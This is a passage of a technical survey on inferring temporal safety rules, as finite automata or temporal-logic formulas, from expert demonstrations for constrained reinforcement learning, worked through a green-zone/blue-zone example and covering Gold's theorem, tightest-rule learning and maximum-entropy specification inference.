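# Learning Temporal Safety Rules from Demonstrations: Inferring the Automaton Behind a Constraint

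## Safety rules as automata, and the problem of learning them

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Because unsafe behaviour can also earn high reward, designers often add rules about what the agent must never do. Some rules concern only the present moment, such as "stay out of the blue zone". Others depend on history, such as "do not enter the blue zone before visiting the green one", and cannot be checked from the agent's current position alone. A common way to enforce a history-dependent rule is to turn it into an automaton, a machine with a few states that tracks the run step by step, and to penalise the agent when the automaton reaches a state that represents a violation.

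Often nobody can write that automaton. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging on a highway, where the right distance to the next vehicle varies with speed, traffic and weather. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, imagine marine scientists who want an underwater robot to inspect a shipwreck and a school of fish while keeping clear of the coral. Such people may find a formal specification very hard to write, but they may well have recordings of earlier missions. Learning temporal safety rules from demonstrations means inferring the automaton from such recordings.

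### Labels, traces and safety rules

An environment can have an enormous number of states (positions, speeds, camera images), but a rule depends on only a few facts about them. A labelling function maps each state to the facts, or labels, that hold there, such as "in the blue zone". As the agent moves from state to state, it produces a sequence of labels called a trace. Rules apply to traces, so two runs that take different routes but produce the same trace either both satisfy a rule or both violate it.

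In formal work, a rule counts as a safety rule only if every trace that breaks it contains a bad prefix, an opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a paper on overriding an agent's unsafe actions during training, uses this definition. The rule against entering the blue zone too early is a safety rule, because nothing the agent does later can undo an early entry. "Visit the green zone at some point" is instead a liveness rule. An agent that hasn't yet visited the zone still could, so no prefix is bad. A safety rule is regular if a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, can recognise all its bad prefixes, and the automaton then represents the rule exactly.

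People often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" means that p holds at every step from now on, and "eventually p" means that it holds now or at some later step. "Next p" means that p holds at the following step. "p until q" means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. "p release q" means that q holds up to and including the step at which p first holds, or for the whole trace if p never does. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), a method that learns formulas from demonstrations, uses all five.

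The formula "not blue until green" is easy to mistake for the zone rule from the opening paragraph, but it also requires the agent to reach green, so an agent that stays away from both zones violates it. The formula combines a safety rule with a liveness requirement. The safety rule alone is "green release not blue".

### The running example

Suppose an agent moves on a floor with a green zone and a blue zone that do not overlap. At each step, the agent's label is g if it is in the green zone, b if it is in the blue zone, and n (neutral) anywhere else. The true rule, the one the expert obeys, is that b may not occur until g has occurred.

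Its safety automaton has three states: *before green*, *after green* and *violated*. It starts in *before green*, where an n leaves it in place, a g moves it to *after green*, and a b moves it to *violated*. The *after green* state loops on all three labels, since nothing the agent does from then on can break the rule. The *violated* state also loops on all three, since a violation cannot be undone. The automaton allows any trace that does not end in *violated*.

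In the trace ngb, n leaves the machine in the before green state, g moves it to after green, and b keeps it there, so the automaton allows the trace. In nbg, n again changes nothing, but b moves the machine to violated, and the g that follows cannot undo this. The shortest bad prefix is nb. The two traces contain the same labels in different orders. A rule that used only the current label would treat the two visits to blue alike, so it would misclassify one of them.

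An automaton's accepted set is the set of all traces it allows. Goodall and Belardinelli use the opposite convention, in which the automaton accepts exactly the bad prefixes and reaching its accepting state is a violation. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states converts one form to the other.

### From automaton to cost

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads, and a reward for each step. The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Its constrained version, which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost signal alongside the reward and a budget d for that cost. The agent then looks for the policy (its way of choosing actions) that solves

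maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over runs.

The zone rule does not fit this model as it stands. When the agent is at the edge of the blue zone, the cost of its next step should depend on whether it has already passed through green, which its position does not record. Pairing the environment's state with the automaton's current state solves this. The pair is called the product state, for example "cell 42, before green", and a floor of 100 cells gives 300 product states. On each step, the environment moves from state s to state s′ with the same probability as before, and the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves from its state q to the corresponding q′. The cost is 1 if that step takes the automaton into violated from either of the other two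 states, and 0 otherwise. The trace ngb then has costs 0, 0, 0, and the trace nbg has costs 0, 1, 0. Because the product state records the history that the rule needs, ordinary algorithms for constrained problems apply.

A run can incur this cost only once, so without discounting the average total cost equals the rule's violation rate, the share of runs that break it. A budget of 0.05 therefore permits one run in twenty to enter blue too early. Goodall and Belardinelli object that constrained Markov decision processes enforce safety only on average, which is often not good enough where a single failure is serious. Discounting weakens the constraint further, because with γ at 0.99 a violation at step 200 counts only about 0.13 times as much as one at the start. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by assigning every violation the same cost whenever it occurs.

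### Automata that people write by hand

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave an early general form of this construction in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They built the cost from three functions. The first translates each step of the environment into a symbol, the second advances an automaton on that symbol, and the third assigns a number to the automaton's new state. They also gave the learning agent the automaton's state, as in the product construction. Their rules included a ban on "dithering" (left, right, left, right, or the reverse) and a ban on moving the same way four times in a row. An agent can break these rules repeatedly, unlike the zone rule, so they counted violations per 100 steps. In the Atari game Breakout, violations of the rule against repeated movement fell from 13.59 per 100 steps for the baseline agent to 0.45, with no loss of score.

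The results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid, were more mixed. At the end of training, the agent with the automaton's state earned more reward and committed fewer violations than the baseline in 4 of 12 environments. In 6, it earned more reward and accumulated less cost over the whole of training. But in one of those 6, where a wheeled robot presses buttons, violations at the end of training rose from 0.009 to 0.147 of the level for an agent trained without constraints. These tasks are a weak test of memory, because touching a hazard is a violation whatever came before. The automaton tracked how close the nearest hazard was, so the gains probably came from that information and are little evidence that remembering history helps.

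Quint and colleagues also tried blocking actions outright. Before each action, the program simulated one step of the automaton, and if that step led to a violation, the agent had to take its next-best action instead. Violations fell to zero. But every rule they tested always left some harmless action available, which is not true for a heavy robot already sliding towards the blue zone.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents a more recent method that takes a temporal-logic task as given, translates it into an automaton, and finds two things for each state: the condition that must stay true there and the goals that would advance the task. For the zone rule, the state before green would have the condition "not blue", and the state after green would have none. One test task, similar to the running example, is to stay out of a region until reaching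 a first goal and then go on to a second. A simulated quadcopter succeeded in 97.5% of runs and a four-legged robot in 87.5%, while the two rival methods succeeded in 0 to 2.5% across all the robots. A simple point-shaped agent averaged 60%, and the spread across its five training runs is consistent with three that always succeeded and two that never did. Success also required reaching both goals, so these figures do not measure obedience to the rule alone.

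Manganaris and colleagues used a signal that is positive while the agent is safe and negative when it is not, and constrained the lowest value it reaches. When they replaced this with the standard sum of costs over a run, success on the tasks with safety constraints dropped from 75.4% to 4.6%. So even a correct automaton can produce a badly trained agent if the cost is hard to learn from. Quint and colleagues had earlier encountered a milder version of this problem. If a cost appears only at the moment of violation and the penalty is large enough to matter, the agent can become needlessly cautious early in training. They addressed this with a graded cost that rises as the automaton nears a violation.

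### The inverse problem

In all of this work, a person supplies the automaton. Quint and colleagues remarked in closing that an agent might learn such constraints from exploration. The related inverse problem is to find a rule from runs by an expert who obeys it.

In the running example, the expert gives three demonstrations, nnn, ngb and gnb. The automaton for the true rule allows all of them. It stays in the "before green" state on nnn and ends in the "after green" state on the other two. The learner must infer an automaton from these three traces.

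The demonstrations alone do not determine the rule. An automaton with a single state that loops on n, g and b allows every trace, so it fits the three demonstrations as well as the true rule does, but it also allows nbg, which the true rule forbids. More demonstrations would not expose the mistake, because this automaton accepts any trace the expert could produce. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, place it at one end of a spectrum. At the other end is the automaton that allows only the demonstrated traces, and other rules that fit lie between them. The true rule allows 14 of the 27 possible traces of length three. The expert has shown three of these, and the data give no way to tell the other 11 from the 13 forbidden traces. Examples of forbidden behaviour would help a great deal, but Bordais and Neider note that collecting them can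 be unrealistic, for instance with self-driving cars.

Researchers call the wider task, with or without automata, inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The learner has the environment, demonstrations by an expert who maximises reward within some unknown constraint, and usually the reward. It must find a constraint that explains the expert's behaviour. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, since different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. Assuming a known reward removes one source of ambiguity, since many combinations of reward and constraint could otherwise explain the same behaviour, but the constraint remains ambiguous.

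A learner could explain an expert's detour with a constraint or with a reward, since the expert may simply dislike something on the direct route. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older field, infers rewards from demonstrations. Liu and colleagues show with a small example why the choice matters. A short path to a goal earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain state. A longer path avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer path. A learner can explain this by forbidding the state or by attaching a penalty of, say, 1.5 to it, which lowers the short path's reward to 8.5. Both explanations reproduce the expert's behaviour. In a new setting where the longer path earns only 8, the agent with the constraint still takes the longer path, but the agent with the penalty goes through the state because 8.5 is more than 8.

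A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, which is a good reason to model a safety rule as a constraint instead. But if the learner infers a prohibition that the expert never had, the agent will follow it just as strictly. Liu and colleagues also report that folding the constraint into a single learned reward makes training more stable, although the constraint is then harder to transfer to new settings.

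These methods can only learn rules that can be expressed with the labels they are given. A learner can discover "no b before the first g" only because someone chose to label the green zone. Without that label, the same expert would have produced nnn, nnb and nnb, and no automaton over n and b could express the true rule.

The literature contains four views on how to choose among the rules that fit the demonstrations. The first is to choose the tightest simple rule. Bordais and Neider cap the number of automaton states and look for an automaton that fits the demonstrations and has a minimal accepted set, meaning that no other fitting automaton within the cap accepts a strictly smaller set. The second is to prefer the rule that is hardest to explain by chance, one that the expert's traces satisfy much more often than aimless behaviour would. The third is to take the reward into account, since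 an expert who passes up an easy reward probably had a rule against taking it. Cho and colleagues turn this idea into a game between a player who proposes constraints and a player who looks for high-reward policies. Supporters of the fourth view doubt that demonstrations alone should determine what is safe, so a person states some prohibitions in advance. In Watanabe and colleagues' method, the learner must respect these prohibitions at every stage of building the automaton.

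## View one: choose the tightest simple rule that fits

In *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, Avellaneda and Petrenko (2019) proposed both parts of this view, the cap on the number of states and the minimal accepted set. A DFA, or deterministic finite automaton, is the kind of automaton described above. The cap prevents memorising because storing a list of traces takes many states, seven for the three demonstrations in the running example. Requiring a minimal accepted set excludes the rule that allows everything, as long as some tighter rule fits.

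*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) presents the leading algorithm for this task. Roy and colleagues value the approach because it needs only the traces and makes no assumptions about the system that produced them. Other methods assume that the system minimises a cost function, or they compare the demonstrations with random runs, which requires a working model of the environment. Roy and colleagues aimed to explain black-box systems, whose inner workings nobody can inspect, rather than to constrain an agent.

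The approach is also attractive for safety because a tight rule seems likely to err by forbidding too much, which usually reduces reward somewhat, rather than by allowing something dangerous. The running example only partly supports this.

### Why allowed traces alone cannot settle the rule

Without the cap on states, which also keeps automata readable, the learning problem has no solution. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the model of learning he used. The learner receives an endless sequence of allowed traces and names a rule after each one. The traces may come in any order and may repeat, but every allowed trace must appear eventually. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it names the same rule every time and that rule is the true one. It need not know when it has reached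 that point. A class of rules is learnable "in the limit" if a single learner succeeds on every rule in the class.

By Gold's theorem, as stated in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021), no learner can identify every language in a class in the limit from positive examples alone if the class contains every finite set of traces and at least one infinite set. The languages recognised by finite automata form such a class, because some automaton recognises any given finite set of traces and the accept-all automaton recognises an infinite one.

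Restricting the class to safety rules does not help. For example, "at most k steps in blue" is a regular safety rule for each k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and so is "any number of steps in blue". The automaton for "at most k" has k + 2 states, one for each count from 0 to k and one for the violation.

Suppose some learner could identify every rule in this family. A teacher can make it fail as follows. The teacher first shows only traces that never touch blue. If this went on for ever, it would be a complete presentation of "at most 0", so the learner must name that rule at some point. The teacher then adds traces with one step in blue until the learner names "at most 1", then traces with two, and so on. At each stage the teacher also works through a fixed list of all traces, showing those that the current limit allows, so that every trace eventually appears. The whole sequence is therefore a complete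 presentation of "any number", but the learner names a new rule at every stage and never settles.

A learner that always guesses the highest count it has seen will eventually be right if a limit exists, but will keep changing its answer if none does. If it guesses "any number" instead and a limit exists, no allowed trace can correct the mistake. Dana Angluin's 1980 characterisation, which Alves also discusses, gives a more general condition. Roughly, each rule in a learnable class needs a finite set of "telltale" traces that no strictly tighter rule in the class allows in full. "Any number" has no such set, because any finite set of traces has a highest count k and so also fits "at most k".

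Forbidden traces would remove the difficulty, because one allowed trace with k steps in blue and one forbidden trace with k + 1 would identify the rule within this family.

### What a cap on the states restores

The teacher's trick works only if there are infinitely many possible rules. Capping automata at n states leaves finitely many rules over a given set of labels. Avellaneda and Petrenko observed that this cap, together with the preference for smaller accepted sets, makes automata identifiable in the limit again.

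If the true rule fits within the cap, any rival that forbids a trace the true rule allows will be ruled out when that trace appears, as it eventually will. There are finitely many rivals, so eventually every surviving rule allows everything the true rule allows. The true rule then allows the smallest set of traces among the survivors, and a learner that picks a minimal accepted set must pick it. With a cap of five states, the family above shrinks to the limits 0 to 3 and "any number", and a single trace with four steps in blue leaves only "any number". If the true rule needs more states than the cap allows, the learner can at best find an approximation, so someone has to guess how many states an unwritten rule needs.

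Bordais and Neider make it possible to say how much evidence this takes. Instead of comparing accepted sets by inclusion, they choose the automaton that accepts the fewest traces of length up to 2n − 2. Its accepted set is also minimal under inclusion, because two automata with at most n states that accept different sets must disagree on some trace within that length. With a cap of three states, that length is four, and the true zone rule allows 63 traces up to it, counting the empty one. A learner that had seen all 63 would have to return the true rule, since any other rule within the cap would forbid one of them or accept more.

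An expert with a goal will not produce those 63 traces. If the expert wants something in the blue zone, it passes through green and goes to blue. It has no reason to enter green twice, or to leave blue and return to green, although the rule permits both. A thousand more recordings of nnn, ngb and gnb would add nothing to the three already collected. The convergence argument depends on the guarantee in Gold's model that every allowed trace eventually appears. Every method that learns from experts is limited by the absence of traces that experts never produce.

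### Shrinking the accepted set step by step

Roy and colleagues search for the automaton with a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a logical formula over yes/no variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. In their encoding, one variable for each combination of state p, label a and state q records whether reading a in p leads to q, and one variable for each state records whether that state is accepting. An automaton with three states and three labels therefore takes 30 variables.

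The algorithm starts from the one-state automaton that accepts everything. Its opening call to the solver looks for any automaton within the cap that accepts all the demonstrations. From then on, each call looks for an automaton that meets four conditions:

- every state has exactly one successor for each label;
- every demonstration ends in an accepting state;
- the new accepted set lies inside the current one, which the formula enforces by running the two automata in parallel and requiring the new one to reject wherever the current one rejects;
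- at least one trace, of length at most n², is accepted by the current automaton and rejected by the new one.

If the solver finds such an automaton, that automaton becomes the current one and the search repeats. If the solver shows that none exists, the algorithm returns the current automaton. The algorithm must stop because the accepted set shrinks with every step and only finitely many automata are within the cap. Roy and colleagues prove that no fitting automaton within the cap accepts a strictly smaller set than the one returned.

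With a cap of three states, one possible run on the running example starts from the automaton that accepts everything. The search then finds "no blue on the first step", which drops the trace b, and next the true rule, "no blue before green", which drops nb. The solver still finds a tighter rule, "no blue before green and no second green", which drops gg. It finds nothing tighter after that, so the algorithm returns this last rule, which is stricter than the true one.

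### A violation has to be permanent

These conditions do not guarantee that the result is a safety automaton. With a cap of two states, the search on the same three demonstrations can return the rule "the number of neutral steps is odd". This automaton switches states on every n and stays in the same state on g and b. It accepts nnn, ngb and gnb, and no automaton with at most two states accepts all three and fewer other traces. But it rejects nn and accepts nnn, so an agent could undo a violation by standing on neutral floor for one more step.

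A larger cap does not fix this. With three states, the search can return a rule under which green and blue alternate, starting with green, and the run may not end between a green and the next blue. This rule allows ngb but not ng. It adds a liveness requirement, since an agent that has entered green must go on to blue.

The fix is to require that a rejecting state lead only to rejecting states, which adds one constraint to the solver's formula for each possible transition. Every prefix of an accepted trace is then accepted too, and rejection becomes a permanent violation state, as a cost function requires. With this condition, a cap of two states leaves only the rule that allows everything, so the running example needs at least three states to yield a rule that forbids anything. Roy and colleagues did not need the condition because they wanted to describe complete executions, not monitor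 an agent partway through one.

### The rivals in the running example

The table lists safety rules that fit the three demonstrations, along with how many states each needs (including the violation state) and how many of the 27 length-three traces each allows.

| Rule | States | Traces allowed | Errors on traces of length three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 1 | 27 | allows 13 forbidden traces |
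| No blue on the first step | 3 | 18 | allows 4 forbidden traces |
| **No blue before green (true rule)** | 3 | 14 | none |
| No blue in the first two steps | 4 | 12 | allows nnb; forbids gbn, gbg and gbb |
| Nothing may follow a step in blue | 3 | 12 | allows nnb; forbids gbn, gbg and gbb |
| No blue before green and no second green | 3 | 8 | forbids 6 allowed traces |
| Green and blue alternate, green first | 3 | 8 | forbids 6 allowed traces |
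| Only the demonstrated traces and their beginnings | 7 | 3 | forbids 11 allowed traces |

The ban on a second green is spurious, and arises only because none of the three short runs entered green twice. It needs no extra states, because in the true automaton the after-green state loops on g, and redirecting that one arrow to the violated state gives the spurious rule. The spurious rule is therefore the same size as the true one but has a strictly smaller accepted set, so choosing the tightest rule means choosing the spurious one. Adjusting the cap on size does not help, since any cap that admits the true rule also admits the spurious one.

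For three of the three-state rules in the table, no other safety automaton of that size that fits the demonstrations accepts a strict subset of the same traces. These rules are "nothing may follow a step in blue", "no blue before green and no second green", and "green and blue alternate". None of their accepted sets contains another, so inclusion cannot rank them, and Roy and colleagues' algorithm returns whichever one the solver happens to reach. Counting accepted traces does not separate the last two either, since both allow 31 traces of length up to four. Breaking the tie requires another measure, such as how improbable the demonstrations would be by chance, which the next view uses.

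"Nothing may follow a step in blue" also shows that a tight rule need not be cautious. Its accepted set is minimal but includes nnb, which the true rule forbids because the agent enters blue without first visiting green. An agent trained under this rule would learn to go straight to blue, provided that the run ends there.

More varied demonstrations would help, but each would rule out only the wrong rules that happen to forbid it. If the expert also produced ggb, the learner could discard both rules that allow eight traces. Another three-state rule would still be tighter than the true one. It requires the agent to visit green before its first step in blue and again before each later one. It allows 13 of the 27 traces, all those that the true rule allows except gbb, so the learner needs to see gbb to discard it.

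### Temporal formulas and the case studies

Roy and colleagues also apply the idea to formulas of linear temporal logic, capping the number of distinct subformulas instead of the number of states. Written without the release operator, the zone rule is "not (not green until blue)", which has only five subformulas. Readers may find a formula easier to check than an automaton, but the search is harder because comparing the accepted sets of two formulas is harder than comparing those of two automata.

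Roy and colleagues tried two algorithms. The semi-symbolic one keeps a current formula and a growing list of traces that it treats as forbidden. The solver proposes a new formula that accepts the demonstrations, rejects the listed traces, and rejects something that the current formula accepts. If the new formula is tighter, it replaces the current one. If not, the program generates a trace that only the new formula accepts and adds it to the list. The other algorithm relies on generated traces alone. In theory, both return a formula with a minimal accepted set. For the semi-symbolic search, this guarantee requires considering distinguishing traces of length up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the maximum number of subformulas. The experiments capped n at ten, which gives a length with over 600 digits. Roy and colleagues searched only up to length 8 and acknowledged that this gives up the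 guarantee.

In the first case study, Roy and colleagues generated 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states and drew 1,000 accepted traces from each, of lengths 1 to 10. On average, the symbolic algorithm needed 0.14 times as many iterations as the earlier algorithm of Avellaneda and Petrenko, which also generates its own negative examples. The average ratio of running times was 1.09, so making fewer but more demanding calls to the solver saved no time. The comparison did not measure how often the learned automaton matched the original, which matters more than speed for a safety rule.

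The second study comes closer to answering it. Roy and colleagues took 12 common formula patterns and drew 10,000 satisfying traces of length 10 from each. One pattern, similar to the zone rule, forbids a₀ from occurring before a₁ if a₁ ever occurs. The semi-symbolic algorithm ran 173.9% faster on average than its rival and found a formula at least as strict as the original in 5 of the 12 cases, compared with 3 for the rival. Even with 10,000 demonstrations, its formulas in the other 7 cases each allowed some trace the original forbids. The shortened search probably explains part of this, but these formulas would be too permissive as safety rules.

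In the third study, Roy and colleagues sorted 10,000 traces from a simulated drone into three clusters and learned formulas for each. The semi-symbolic algorithm was 260.73% faster on average. One formula amounts to "either the drone always glides or it never glides". In another, every change in yaw (the direction the nose points) is accompanied by a change in roll. These formulas are informative descriptions of how this drone flew, but they would be odd safety rules. Under the first, a drone that has once used its engine may never again cut thrust, even to land.

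### How hard the search is

Learning a small automaton is hard even with examples of both allowed and forbidden traces. According to Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with such examples is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an automaton whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest.

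Much less is known about learning from allowed traces alone. Bordais and Neider gave the first result of this kind, proving that their counting version of the problem is NP-complete. They note that finding a minimal accepted set without counting might be easier. The best known bound on the number of solver calls in Roy and colleagues' algorithm is exponential in the cap, but in Bordais and Neider's tests, which reused the 28 samples of the first case study, the algorithm took at most about 20 steps. The calls themselves are slow, however. With three labels and caps of seven or eight states, the algorithm took at least 500 seconds on 10 of the 28 samples.

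Finding the smallest formula that fits is no easier in general. Mascle and colleagues studied formulas built from "next", "eventually", "always", "and" and "or", without "until" or negation. They found that finding the smallest one that separates allowed from forbidden traces is NP-complete if the permitted operators include "next" with "and", "next" with "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or", even with only two or three labels. Otherwise it takes polynomial time. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, also covered "until" and "release". They found the problem NP-complete when a formula may use any number of two-place operators, but solvable in polynomial time for linear temporal logic when that number is fixed beforehand. The zone rule needs only one, so a designer who correctly guessed that one was enough could search for the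 rule efficiently.

Those results on formulas assume that forbidden traces are available, which changes what counts as a good answer. Roy and colleagues build on the encoding of formulas in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018), where the goal is to find the smallest formula that accepts the allowed traces and rejects the forbidden ones. With allowed traces only, the smallest formula is always "true", which allows every trace. Adding the forbidden trace nbg to the running example rules out both "everything allowed" and "no blue on the first step". The true rule still fits, but so do other three-state rules, such as "no green after blue".

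For safety rules with only a few states, computational hardness is the smaller problem. In the running example, a solver can check every three-state automaton almost instantly, but the answer it returns is still wrong.

### Tight rules without memory

A tight boundary around allowed behaviour can also be learned without automata. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) describe each step of a demonstration by numerical features, such as the robot's speed and its distance from hazards in 16 directions. A one-class decision tree, which learns from examples of a single class, then splits the feature space into boxes around the expert's data. The method treats everything outside the boxes as forbidden, and the tree translates directly into a readable logical formula.

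In a simple navigation example, the expert moves from one corner of a square to the opposite one and avoids a forbidden region. The tree yields six prohibitions, most of which cover places where there is nothing to gain. Baert and colleagues train a reward-seeking agent under all six, count how often it breaks each one, and drop those it rarely breaks, because the expert probably had no reason to go to those places anyway. The one prohibition that remains covers the forbidden region. This pruning discards accidental bans, which the automaton methods have no way to do, but it uses the reward, so the method is no longer free of assumptions about goals.

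Because the tree judges each step on its own, it cannot express a rule about order. In the running example, the demonstrations contain all three labels, so a learner without memory forbids none of them and allows all 27 traces. A feature recording whether the agent has already visited green would let the tree express the zone rule, but someone would have to suspect beforehand that the visit to green mattered.

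Baert and colleagues argue that policies inside the learned region are safe, but their argument requires the region to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A union of boxes is not always convex, although they say it is, and the two boxes in their own navigation example form an L. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. In simulations where robots had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards, agents trained under the learned rules came close to the reward and cost of agents trained under the true rules.

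The rules did worse when Baert and colleagues moved them between tasks, although the hazards were the same. Rules learned from the goal task were too permissive for pushing a box. A point-shaped robot following them incurred a true cost of 54.5, against 26.2 under rules learned from pushing. The pushing rules were too strict for the goal task. The robot's cost was only 4.5, against 27.9 under the goal task's own rules, but its reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5.

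## View two: choose the rule that chance explains least

On this view, a rule is credible if the demonstrations satisfy it far more often than random actions would. A warehouse worker who never enters a distant storeroom gives little evidence of a rule against entering it, because someone wandering at random would rarely end up there either. A worker who walks around a marked square in the main aisle every day gives much better evidence of a rule against stepping on it. Because the comparison is between two rates, the demonstrations need not satisfy the rule every time. A single slip by the expert only lowers the true rule's score, whereas it eliminates that rule from Roy and colleagues' search, which considers only automata that allow every demonstration.

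### The random-action score

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) turned this comparison into a formula. They assume that the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities, that all runs have the same length, and that the demonstrator satisfies the unknown rule at some average rate p. Following the principle of maximum entropy, they pick the most random of the many patterns of behaviour with that rate, to avoid assuming anything else about the demonstrator.

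Let q be the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy the rule. The model starts from the probability of each run under random actions. It multiplies that probability by p/q if the run satisfies the rule and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not. If k of m demonstrations satisfy the rule, their log-likelihood is, apart from a term that is the same for every rule,

k ln(p/q) + (m − k) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

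The learner does not know p, so it uses the observed share k/m. The expression then becomes m times D, where

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability p and one with probability q. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. The learner returns the candidate rule with the highest D.

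A rule and its opposite have the same D, so a rule that the expert nearly always breaks would get a high score. To correct this, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the expert does at least as well as random actions, and they set the score to zero whenever p is below q.

### The score in the running example

The three demonstrations nnn, ngb and gnb satisfy all the rules below, so p is 1 and D reduces to ln(1/q). If random actions make each label equally likely at each step, q is the share of the 27 length-three traces that the rule allows.

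| Rule | q | Score per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 27/27 | 0 |
| No blue on the first step | 18/27 | 0.41 |
| **No blue before green (true rule)** | 14/27 | 0.66 |
| No blue in the first two steps | 12/27 | 0.81 |
| No blue before green and no second green | 8/27 | 1.22 |
| Only the demonstrated traces and their beginnings | 3/27 | 2.20 |

Scoring rules this way improves on asking only whether a rule fits, because the rule that allows everything gets the lowest possible score. But three over-strict or mistaken rules score higher than the true one. The spurious ban on a second green scores 1.22 and the true rule 0.66, which over three demonstrations makes the ban about 5.4 times as likely.

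Changing the environment would not reverse that order. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if the same demonstrations satisfy two rules, and every run that satisfies one also satisfies the other, the narrower rule scores at least as high, because random actions cannot satisfy it more often. The score can also compare rules when neither accepted set contains the other, which inclusion alone cannot do. Among nested rules that fit equally well, choosing by score gives the tightest, as in the first view.

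The error comes from assuming that the demonstrator acts at random apart from obeying the rule. Of the 14 length-three traces that the true rule allows, 6 enter green more than once. A random but obedient demonstrator would avoid all 6 with probability (8/14)³, or 0.19, over three runs and 0.004 over ten. Ten runs without a second visit to green therefore count as strong evidence of a ban, even though the expert was only taking an efficient route.

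Tolerating noise has a similar drawback. Suppose nine demonstrations out of ten obey the true rule and the tenth is the slip nbg. The true rule still scores 0.34, against 0 for allowing everything, so the slip does little harm. But suppose the expert sometimes enters green twice. If one of four demonstrations is ggb and the other three obey the spurious ban, the true rule scores 0.66 and the ban only 0.44. If only one of seven is ggb, the ban scores 0.68, which is higher than the true rule's score. The learner has in effect dismissed a legitimate run as a mistake, whereas under the first view one ggb would have eliminated the ban.

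### What a prior can repair

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by a prior, the weight a rule has before anyone looks at the demonstrations. The 2017 method gives all candidates equal weight. A prior that penalises complicated rules would only partly address narrowness. Like the cap on states, a penalty based on the number of states helps exclude the rule that only lists the demonstrated traces, but not the ban on a second green.

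Counting the arrows between different states does help. The true automaton has two such arrows and the spurious one has three. Suppose each arrow lowers a rule's log prior by ln 27, or about 3.3, because describing it means choosing among three starting states, three labels and three destinations. Each demonstration that obeys both rules adds 0.56 to the spurious rule's log-likelihood advantage. After three demonstrations the advantage is 1.7, so the prior keeps the true rule ahead. After six it is 3.4, and the spurious rule scores higher. This advantage grows with every recording of the same habits while the prior stays fixed, so a simplicity prior favors the true rule only while demonstrations are few. A prior also cannot recover a true rule that is missing from the list of candidates.

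### Searching a list of candidates

Computing q is the slow part of the method. Computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, although simulation gives an estimate and, for small environments, a compact data structure gives the exact value. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compute q for fewer rules by arranging the candidates in a graph from narrow to wide, with a link wherever one rule implies another. The search starts with the narrowest rules and computes q for a rule only if it accepts more demonstrations than each of its immediate predecessors. Otherwise a narrower rule with the same fit would score at least as high.

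They tested this on a robot in a grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. The requirements to recharge and avoid lava were given. The method had to infer from five demonstrations that a robot that has been in water must also visit a drying tile before it recharges. The candidates were 930 formulas from a small grammar, each combined with the known task. The search computed q for 172 of them, took about 95 seconds and returned exactly the intended requirement.

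This success is hard to separate from the choice of grammar. The grammar contained the drying rule but left out most of the peculiar, narrow rules that would have fitted the five runs even better. A prior would otherwise have had to penalize those rules.

### What the agent controls

The 2017 model changes the probability of whole runs, including the parts that depend on luck. Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors. The left one is safe, and in the right one a gust blows the agent into a forbidden zone half the time. An agent choosing at random obeys the rule in 75% of runs, while the demonstrator obeys it in 95%. The model multiplies the probability of every safe run by 0.95/0.75, so it predicts that the demonstrator takes the right corridor in 37% of runs and that the gust then spares it 86% of the time, although the demonstrator cannot influence the gust. A real demonstrator would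 have to take the right corridor in only 10% of runs to reach 95%. The model therefore gives precautions too little weight as evidence, because it attributes part of a careful agent's safety to luck.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, corrected this by letting each action depend only on what has already happened. Their model works backwards from the end of a run:

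- At the end, the value V is θ if the run satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not.
- The value Q of an action is the average of V over the action's possible outcomes.
- Before a choice, V is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over the available actions.
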